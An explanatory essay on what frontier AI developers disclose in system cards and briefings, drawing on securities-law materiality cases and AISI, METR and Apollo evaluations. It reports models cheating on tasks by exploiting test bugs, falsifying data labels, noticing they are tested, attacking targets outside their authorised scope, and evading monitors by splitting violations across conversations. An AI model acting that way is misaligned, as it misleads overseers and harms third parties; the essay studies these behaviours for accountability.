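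Anthropic did not have sole control over access to Mythos. Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026) covers a letter in which lawmakers cite reports that the White House had opposed wider access.

### A narrow or a wide briefing

A developer has good reason to brief a small group first, because until a patch exists, most people can do little with the details of a flaw except leak them. Once the patch comes out, attackers can study it to see what it repairs. Mythos built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), and its Windows exploits cost roughly $2,000 each. A hospital may need days to test a patch and arrange downtime, so it should hear in advance that many patches are coming.

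Unauthorised people can get into a model even when it is shared with only a small group. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Each organisation added to the group brings more staff and contractors through whom outsiders could gain access.

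A narrow briefing also favours the companies that receive it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the first partners, sell security products and could improve them before their rivals had the model. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports critics' complaints that members see the danger before everyone else, and argues that the new sharing rules make this worse because outsiders depend on what members pass on. That argument seems too harsh, because a bank is better off with a second-hand warning than with none, although it has no way to check what the members left out.

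Developers can avoid much of this conflict by treating the warning, the model and the details of each flaw separately. The maintainers of a program need the details. The model can go to organisations with the skill and security to handle it. Everyone exposed can have the warning, because it is of little use to attackers. For example, a developer can tell hospitals to expect several times the usual number of security updates, keep staff free to install them and require a second login step. Anthropic published advice of this kind in its May update, more than six weeks after the announcement, although it could have done so on the first day.

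### A checklist for a partner briefing

A developer preparing a briefing should cover:

- what the model can do that earlier models could not, with an example from the recipient's own field;
- which of the recipient's systems or products are probably affected;
- what the recipient should do, in order of urgency, and what it can do if no patch exists yet;
- the dates of partner access and public launch, and any disclosure deadlines;
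- how sure the developer is, and who else has checked the claim;
- what the recipient may pass on to its suppliers, customers and regulators;
- who else is getting the briefing, at least by type of organisation;
- what happens if access to the model ends suddenly;
- a named contact, and a date for the next update.

Some signs of a poor briefing are easy to spot:

- It states a risk but gives the recipient nothing to do about it.
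- It arrives too late for the recipient to act before launch.
- It calls the safeguards strong without giving any test results.
- A software maintainer and a hospital receive the same text.
- The only remedy on offer is the developer's own paid product.
- The recipient must agree to secrecy before learning whether the risk affects it, and then cannot warn its own suppliers.

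## Deciding which facts are material and which may be withheld

Developers run thousands of tests on a frontier model, and a report with every result would be unreadable and could help attackers. A developer therefore has to decide which facts its readers need, and then whether it has a good reason to withhold any of them.

California's SB 53 does not define when an omission is material. The most detailed tests come from US securities law, because investors have been suing companies over omissions for decades. None of the cases below concerns AI. A court applying SB 53 would not have to follow them but would probably consider them.

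### When an omitted fact is material

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), TSC shareholders had to vote on selling the company's assets to National Industries, which already owned 34 percent of TSC. The two companies sent them a document that recommended the deal and cited an investment bank's opinion that shareholders would get a substantial premium over the market price. It did not mention a later letter in which the bank valued part of the payment at about $3.50 a unit, when the market price was $5.25. By one calculation, the lower value cut the premium on common shares from 22 percent to 2 percent.

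The lower court had asked whether a reasonable shareholder "might" consider a fact important. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury their shareholders in trivia. It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have considered the missing fact important when deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The shareholder does not have to prove that the fact would have changed the vote. The Court found that whether the bank's letter met this test was not obvious enough to decide without a trial.

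The total mix of information matters for a system card too. Another way around a safeguard adds little if the card already describes several similar ones, but if the card lists no successful attempts, a single success changes how readers judge the safeguard.

The test is harder to apply to events that may never happen, which include most of the risks in a system card. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed such events in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although its managers had been discussing one with another company since 1976. Shareholders who had sold their stock before the merger announcement sued. Basic argued for a fixed rule under which merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on the deal's price and structure.

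Under the Supreme Court's test, whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its magnitude, so even an unlikely event can be material if it would be big enough. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* describes this as multiplying the two, but the Court wrote of balancing them. Balancing suits AI better, since nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a model will help someone release a pathogen.

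The U.S. Supreme Court judged how likely a merger was by looking for signs that senior people took it seriously, such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. At an AI company, a comparable sign would be that a test result reached the board or delayed the launch. The company would then struggle to argue that no outsider would have found the result important.

Companies have also proposed statistical significance as a threshold for materiality. Matrixx Initiatives, which sold a cold remedy called Zicam, had received reports that users lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material. The Court unanimously rejected this argument in March 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence that is not statistically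 significant, so reasonable investors sometimes would too, the New York Times reported.

However, the mere existence of such reports is not enough. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* quotes the Court as looking to their "source, content, and context". Reports from three experienced testers who can reproduce the same dangerous failure may therefore matter more than thirty vague complaints from anonymous users.

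Matrixx had also issued a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* points out that the company had not run any studies on loss of smell. A developer makes the same mistake if it writes that it "found no evidence" of a risk it never tested for.

### Half-truths, silence and opinions

A company does not always have to disclose a material fact. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) involved a Macquarie subsidiary that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule that would stop most ships from using this oil. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers had rented less storage, and its share price fell by about 41 percent.

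The Court held unanimously that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), which bans misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. The investor has to point to a statement that the omission made misleading. In the Court's example of a half-truth, a land seller tells the buyer about two possible new roads nearby but not about a third that might cut through the property. By this reasoning, a developer tells a half-truth if it describes its cyber tests and reports only the good results, but not if it publishes nothing about cyber risk.

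Under this rule, as the Court had acknowledged in the Matrixx case, a company can control what it has to disclose by controlling what it says. A 200-page system card contains hundreds of statements that an omission could make misleading, while a one-page card contains only a few, so the half-truth rule on its own would favour the developer with the shorter card.

Legislators can avoid this by listing what a document must contain. In Macquarie, the Court contrasted Rule 10b-5(b) with section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the document a company files before it sells new shares to the public. Under section 11, the company is also liable for leaving out a material fact "required to be stated". Similarly, a developer that leaves a required item out of SB 53's risk summaries or the EU Code's Model Report has not met its obligations, even if the rest of the document misleads nobody.

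System cards also contain many opinions, such as "we believe the remaining risk is low". The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued it over payments from drug makers. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion, or what it knew at the time, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

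For example, an investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is lawful will assume the company has looked into the question. If the company never asked a lawyer, or its lawyers disagreed, the investor needs to know. The Court did not require companies to report every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's when six senior colleagues had approved the conduct. Similarly, a developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" implies that someone competent tested them under realistic conditions. If the testers worked only in English and the model is about to launch in forty languages, the developer should say so.

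### Readers who are not investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. It presumes that information about health or safety is material. If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, such as people with an illness, the FTC asks what a reasonable member of that group would understand.

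These tests protect people who buy shares or products. Regulators and people at risk make different decisions, so they may need facts that hardly matter to an investor. In Basic, the Court adopted a formula that weighs an event "in light of the totality of the company activity". Patients could die if a weakness lets an attacker shut down one rural hospital, yet that weakness may be too small to interest the shareholders of a very large company. Investors can also spread their money over many companies, while a patient having a heart attack depends on the nearest hospital. A developer writing for people at risk should therefore give more weight to severe and irreversible harm, even if it is unlikely.

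Regulators have specialists and can ask follow-up questions, so they are less likely to be overwhelmed by trivia, although an official who receives a 400-page file on launch day still could be. Their first decision is often only whether to ask for more information. It is therefore sensible for a confidential report to a regulator to use the standard that the Court rejected for shareholders, under which a fact is material if the reader might consider it important.

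The total mix of information also depends on the reader. Security researchers may all know about a jailbreak that has circulated online for a week, but a hospital manager probably does not. A warning on page 180 of a system card is public, but the manager is unlikely to see it.

In the TSC case, the U.S. Supreme Court also described the ordinary test in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under that test, a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do. This wording does not mention shares or products, so it is the easiest to adapt. A developer can replace "reasonable person" with a reasonable official, software maintainer or patient.

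### How to check a draft

A developer can turn these tests into a procedure:

1. **List the risk facts before writing the text.** Include unfavourable and unfinished test results, incidents, objections from staff, findings by outside evaluators, and the limits of each test. Someone other than the author of the public text should make the list.
2. **Name the decision that each fact could change.** An official may ask for a delay, a partner may disconnect a system, and a patient group may object. If nobody's decision could change, the developer can usually leave the fact out.
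3. **For risks that may never materialise, write down the probability and the severity.** A rough description is enough if nobody can give a number. Note who in the company took the risk seriously and what they did about it.
4. **Read the draft without the fact.** Ask what a reasonable reader would conclude, and whether that reader would feel misled on learning the fact later.
5. **Check the basis of each opinion.** Wherever the draft says "we believe", find out who looked into the question, how, and who disagreed.
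6. **Compare the draft with the legal lists of required content.** A required item has to go in whether or not the draft misleads without it.
7. **Record every material fact left out.** Note the reason, who decided, the date and what would change the decision.

People who look back after an accident tend to think it was likely all along, so it is useful to have a dated record of what the company knew and how it judged the risk at the time. Such a record can also hurt the company, especially if the only reason it gives for withholding a result is that the result looked bad, so some companies will be tempted to keep none. But a company without records would have trouble showing that its statements were honest and reasonable, which is its defence under SB 53.

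### Example: three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can run without stopping, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR used more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

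The model often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
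| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable |

Suppose a draft system card said only that METR had measured a time horizon of 11.3 hours. The figure is correct and comes from METR's standard method, but a reader would take it for a solid measurement, and METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The draft would also omit that METR had detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

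These omissions affect readers differently. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly the same as the figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. An official who worries about AI systems taking over AI research would want to know that the lower figure depends on a scoring rule. A software company would probably care more about the cheating, because an agent that exploits tests could deliver code that passes every check and still does not work. Publishing only the 270-hour figure would mislead in the other direction by giving the model credit for tasks it had not solved as intended.

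METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. The basis for this conclusion matters because it is an opinion, and METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A draft that quoted the conclusion directly after the 11.3-hour time horizon would suggest that this figure supports it.

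OpenAI could fairly point out that the instructions in a test can influence how often a model cheats, as METR itself says. This is a reason to describe the test conditions next to the cheating result, but not to leave the result out. A fair version takes four sentences:

METR's standard scoring, which counts cheating as failure, gave the model a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It detected more cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

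A developer that reports much less misbehavior in a later model should also say whether it trained the model against its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Such training can push a model to conceal its intentions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

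### Example: a safeguard that fails in 3 of 200 attempts

In this hypothetical case, expert testers try 200 times to get a model's help with a dangerous biological task. The safeguard fails three times. The draft system card reads, "Our safeguards held in testing."

The observed failure rate is 1.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.3 to 4.3 percent. The test is too small to show whether the safeguard fails about once in 300 attempts or once in 23. The table shows what different failure rates would mean after public release.

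| Failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30 | 231 |
| 1.5% | 150 | 46 |
| 4.3% | 430 | 16 |

At the observed rate, someone who tries 46 times has an even chance of getting through. Most readers of "our safeguards held" would not expect that, so the statement is misleading at best, and false if it means the safeguards held every time.

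The table rests on several assumptions:

- **The real attempts resemble the test attempts.** Most users are less skilled than expert testers, which would lower the rate. Determined attackers may have more time than the testers did, which would raise it.
- **The 200 attempts were independent.** If the testers wrote ten prompts and tried twenty small variations of each, they learned much less than the number 200 suggests, and the true interval is wider.
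- **Attackers do not learn from each other.** This one is the least realistic. Someone who finds a prompt that works will use it again and may post it online, after which nearly every attempt could succeed until the developer blocks it.
- **The safeguard stays the same, and nothing else stops the attacker.** A developer that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests could keep most people from ever reaching 46 attempts.

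The figure of 150 therefore illustrates the rate and should not go into a system card as a forecast. The developer should publish the test result and describe the conditions.

Whether the three failures are material depends largely on what the model revealed. If it repeated a paragraph from a school textbook, the omission may not matter much, although the draft would still need correcting. If it solved a problem that usually stops would-be attackers, even one failure is material, because the possible harm is so large. If the previous model had failed once in 200 attempts, the difference between one failure and three could easily be chance, but a developer that left out the three failures for that reason would be repeating Matrixx's argument.

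The developer may fix the safeguard before launch. It can then say so, but it should also say how it tested the fix. Repeating the three prompts that had worked shows only that those three no longer work. Even a new test with no failures in 200 attempts would leave room for a true failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent. A fair version of the draft might read:

> The safeguard blocked 197 of 200 attempts by expert testers. In the other three, the model gave specific help with one step of the task. We have since changed the filter, and it blocked all 200 new attempts. The failure rate could still be about 1 percent.

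### Reasons for withholding

In Basic, the company's side argued that merger talks need secrecy. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the need for secrecy does not affect whether a fact is material, though it may affect whether the company has to disclose it. Developers should also record their answers to these two questions separately, because a fact they cannot publish is easily mistaken for one that nobody needs to know.

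*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing information about models that developers use in their own sensitive work, such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining company infrastructure. It proposes disclosures in four categories: the models' capabilities, how the company uses them, the safety measures and the internal rules. Much of the reasoning also applies to a public release.

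**Trade secrets.** A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method can easily meet this definition. A safeguard's failure rate is less likely to, because a competitor could hardly build anything with it. Charnock and colleagues note that disclosing how much computing power a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy. They suggest publishing a simplified figure that shows the trend without the amounts. If even that is too revealing, the company can give the details to regulators or to outsiders bound by a confidentiality agreement. Some secrets lose their value over time, so a developer can tell a regulator first and publish after a short delay.

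Publishing such figures may also lead competitors to speed up their own internal AI research when they see that a company has shifted much of its computing power to it. That is an argument for reporting the figures confidentially to a regulator, who has no reason to race.

**Security.** Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. A company can usually describe its alignment practices without exposing a weakness. Publishing the exact design of a monitoring system is riskier, because an attacker or a misaligned model could use it to avoid detection. The company can still say that it monitors the model, what behaviour it looks for and how it responds.

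**Dangerous technical detail** includes prompts that defeat a safeguard, working attack code and instructions for making a pathogen. An attacker who learns only that such prompts exist gains much less than one who has them, but still learns that trying is worthwhile. A developer may therefore have good reason to delay its public statement by a few days while it fixes the problem, but it should tell the regulator and any exposed partners immediately.

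**Classified findings.** A developer that learns its model's result on the US government's classified cyber benchmark may be legally unable to publish it. It can still avoid statements that the result would make misleading, such as saying that government testers raised no concerns when they did. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court treated "no comment" as generally equivalent to silence, so declining to comment is safer than a denial. The developer should ask the agency well before launch to agree on an unclassified sentence about the result, because officials may need weeks to clear one.

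Companies do withhold material facts to avoid embarrassment, but that is not a good reason to do so. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential reports can protect a company's public reputation but cannot stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate. They also cite METR's concern that companies might examine themselves less closely if they had to publish whatever they found. This concern is probably the best argument for having a confidential channel as well as a public one, but it does not justify leaving a bad result out of both.

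### Removing the method and keeping the conclusion

Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a general version of a report, with sensitive passages redacted where necessary, and giving a detailed version to regulators or trusted evaluators. For example, they propose that a developer state what share of the changes to its training process human experts review, and how they do so. Readers would learn whether people still check the work of AI systems, without learning how the training process works.

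For each finding, a developer can separate the conclusion from the method. The conclusion covers what went wrong, in which model version, how often, how severe the result was and whether the problem still exists. The method covers how to reproduce the problem. Most readers need only the conclusion to make their decisions. The table applies this distinction to hypothetical findings.

| Reason for redacting | Remove from the public text | Keep in the public text |
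|---|---|---|
| Dangerous detail | The three prompts that got past the biological safeguard, and the model's answers | Three failures in 200 attempts, the general kind of help the model gave, and whether the fix worked |
| Security | The rules a monitoring system uses to flag behaviour | The kinds of behaviour it looks for, and how many planted violations it missed in a test |
| Trade secret | The amount of computing power that internal models use | Whether their share rose or fell, and roughly by how much |
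| Classified finding | The test and its result | Any unclassified sentence the agency has approved, and no reassurance that conflicts with the result |

The developer should then mark and explain each gap, as SB 53 requires. An explanation such as "We removed three prompts because they could help an attacker" is enough. An unmarked gap is worse because readers will assume they have the whole account.

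The developer then has to repeat step 4 of the procedure on the public text, because redaction can make a balanced paragraph misleading. Suppose the original states that the monitoring system caught 95 of 100 planted violations but missed all five that the model had split across several conversations. If the developer removes the second half for security reasons, the public learns about the 95 percent success rate but not the weakness. The developer would do better to state that the system missed five violations of the same type, and that the company is withholding the type until it has a fix. The developer should also set a date for reviewing the redaction, because the security reason may no longer apply once the fix is in place.

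Someone outside the company should see the full version and be free to say whether the public one is fair. This is difficult to arrange. Under its confidentiality agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and it says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A contract could solve much of this problem by letting the developer remove specified technical details but not the evaluator's conclusions.

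Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later use the written record against them. That seems too optimistic, because the record deters a company only if someone eventually compares it with what the company knew.

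## How missing information is found

To notice that a document omits a fact, a reader has to compare it with something else, such as an earlier promise, an older report, an independent test or an employee's memory. Anyone can compare public documents, but a result that a company never published will come out only through people with access to the model or tests run on it.

### Comparing a card with the company's other documents

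In February 2026 a comparison with OpenAI's own safety framework led to a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that it had complied, Fortune reported. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Outsiders could read the disputed sentence, but they had to rely largely on OpenAI's own tests to judge the model's autonomy. A developer that notices an ambiguity should correct the framework before a model reaches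 the threshold, because an interpretation that first appears at launch will look like an excuse even if it is sincere.

Companies also change their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Someone who had only the final version would not have known that xAI's model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

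Comparing a model's system card with the previous model's shows which tests have disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company dropped two older tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) because recent models scored too high for the tests to be useful. The card also has a change log, where OpenAI noted on 9 September that it had removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion", and on 22 September that it had corrected the scores on a health test because of a misconfiguration. Without the log, only readers who had saved the first version would have noticed these changes.

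OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because it changes its tests, graders and policies over time. A model may score better than last year's only because the test got easier. The comparison is fair if the developer runs the old model through the new test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the Astra card.

Sometimes a company releases a model without a model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. But paying subscribers could already use the model, and in the 2023 White House commitments Google had promised a report for every significant new public release. The first card was short, and critics complained that it did not mention Google's own safety framework.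 Google later published fuller documentation. Its defence would be weaker today under SB 53, because offering a model to the public for ordinary use counts as deployment even if the company calls it an experiment.

### What transparency scores measure

Researchers also compare many developers using a fixed list of criteria. This makes it easy to see where one company omits information that its competitors disclose.

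Stelling and colleagues graded the promises in twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each criterion between 0 and 100 percent, with lower marks for phrases like "may consider" than for firm commitments. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33, while Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would reach 54 percent, so much of the gap does not depend on new research. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and none committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. (SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.)

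*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers safety as well as training data, computing power and how people use the models. Its researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 40, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The researchers had revised the indicators, which may explain part of the fall. For the first edition, in 2023, they collected public information themselves. For the 2024 edition they asked companies to submit transparency reports, and 14 did. Some of those reports contained information that the companies had not published before.

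A narrower standard is more useful to a reviewer who wants to judge one safety claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists what developers should report about their chemical and biological tests. Graders give a report one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and zero otherwise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked. All three were weak on examples of the test questions and on test conditions, such as which tools the model had and how hard the testers tried to get its best performance. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have tailored them to it.

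The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses governments rather than developers. It uses 22 indicators in six areas to examine how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI, based on public information up to 31 August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report warns against reading the results as a ranking, and a country's result cannot show whether any particular company is honest. But the findings suggest that in most of these countries a developer could leave an incident out of its report without much risk that a public reporting system would reveal it.

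The graders check what a company or government has written, not what it has done, so none of these scores shows that a report is true. Suppose a developer writes that 40 biologists took the same test as its model, when only 12 did. A grader would still give it full marks for reporting the number. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also did not judge how good a process was, so a company could earn marks for a threshold it had set far too high.

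Scores also depend on what the researchers count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' safety practices more broadly, also gave Google DeepMind 20 percent, but gave Meta only 5 percent. A high score is still useful, because a company that makes many specific statements gives outsiders more to check and is easier to catch if it lies.

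### Testing by outsiders

How much outside testers find depends on how long they have, what they can access and which version of the model they test. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its chain of thought at high volume for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

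Despite the large apparent improvement, Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, in about 41 percent of samples at one setting and 51 percent at the highest. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a growing problem across the field, since dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI printed Apollo's doubts in the card next to the results. If it had quoted only the 17 in 10,000 figure, readers would have had a much more favourable view of the results than the testers did.

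Some test results are published long after launch. On 1 December, the British government institute AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Customers who adopted GPT-6 Astra in September knew from its card that it had reached the Critical level, but they did not have this comparison. AISI disclosed that it had disabled the model's safeguards, that no security staff were defending the network, and that a mistake in the router settings had given the models a better starting position than intended. Developers could use this list of limitations as a template for their own cards.

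### The AISI results on GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would stay within its instructions during a difficult cybersecurity exercise. The exercise was simulated, so no real system was at risk. In the simulation, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts had failed. In some runs, Astra attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise.

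OpenAI began rolling out the model on 3 September. AISI published its own post on 28 September, according to AISI's blog. The full results are in Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*.

| | OpenAI's system card, 3 September | AISI's report, 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attack, under the usual instructions | 60 of 499 (12%) | 29% |
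| Runs with an attack, under stricter instructions | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 4 of 49 (8%), in the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks |
| Rates for earlier models | None | GPT-5.6 Sol 6%; GPT-5.5 0% |

AISI made the simulation more realistic between the two rounds, so the 12 and 29 percent in the table are not directly comparable, though a reader could easily conclude from them that OpenAI had understated the problem. The two figures for stricter instructions are even less comparable, because the later one comes only from the ten scenarios most likely to go wrong. In those scenarios, the usual instructions had led to an attack in 26 of 50 runs.

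The more important difference is the missing comparison with earlier models. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026), the summary published with the launch, that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". But in AISI's exercise, Astra went out of bounds more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI left this finding out of the overview. It reported the finding in the full card, but without the figures for earlier models, so readers could not tell that going out of bounds had become more common.

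OpenAI can reasonably answer part of this criticism. It based its claim on its own tests, including a simulation of 54,218 ordinary tasks from its staff, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A model can behave better than another in everyday work but worse in a hard hacking exercise. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, and it accepts that they would probably have stopped much of the behaviour. AISI's main reservation about its own results is that Astra may have attacked partly because it had noticed that the environment was fake. On 9 September OpenAI added a statement to the card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

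The public documents do not show whether OpenAI had the figures for earlier models on launch day, when AISI was still running follow-up experiments. The case is weak evidence of concealment, but it shows clearly how a summary can mislead when the full document is more balanced. One more sentence in the overview would have been enough to prevent this: "In a simulated exercise by AISI, Astra attacked targets outside its authorised scope in 12 percent of runs." By 20 October the change log listed no update to AISI's results in the card, although the comparison with earlier models had been public for three weeks.

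Careful readers found the original result. The security company Socket drew attention to it in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* before AISI published anything. Socket concluded that Astra had behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but that this did not prove it would respect its limits everywhere.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside tester sees the model but usually not the list of tests the developer ran. An evaluator inside the company may see both, and so is better placed to notice that a bad result is missing from the card.

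Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. By the end of November, METR, SecureBio and Accenture had "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other organisations are more specific about what evaluators can see, which may include source code and training data. "Employee-like access" could mean broad or fairly limited access, since employees of the same company often have very different permissions.

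Evaluators who are given access to information may still not be free to publish it. Goodfire will publish findings from its work at OpenAI, but neither company's commitment gives embedded evaluators a general right to publish whatever they find. In earlier work, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It received the unredacted text, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, then assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns another Anthropic report, METR drew on five passages that the public cannot read, and it tried to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence. Readers still have to trust METR about those passages, but they know where the gaps are and that someone outside the company has looked at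 them. At OpenAI, by contrast, METR needed the company's approval before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Embedded evaluators depend on the company for continued access and may become reluctant to embarrass people they work with every day. They see only the systems the company shows them, unless they have the right to search for themselves. Before relying on one, a regulator should ask who can end the arrangement, whether the evaluator sells other services to the company, and whether it can report a concern without permission.

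### Employees and investigations after an incident

Employees may know things that no document contains, such as that a manager stopped a test early or that a team objected to the launch. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Other employees, such as a salesperson who overhears that a safeguard failed, would have to rely on more general laws.

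A whistleblower usually knows only some of the relevant facts. An engineer may know that a test went badly but not that the company fixed the problem and repeated the test a week later. Outsiders often cannot verify the claim either, unless the employee can identify a document that a regulator then demands. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful when they tell an authority exactly what to request.

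After an incident, investigators can read the logs to establish what a model did in real conditions. In July 2026 AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* reports unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), identifies the most severe case as an attempt by Anthropic's Mythos 5 to attack people unconnected to the test. AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common such behaviour is.

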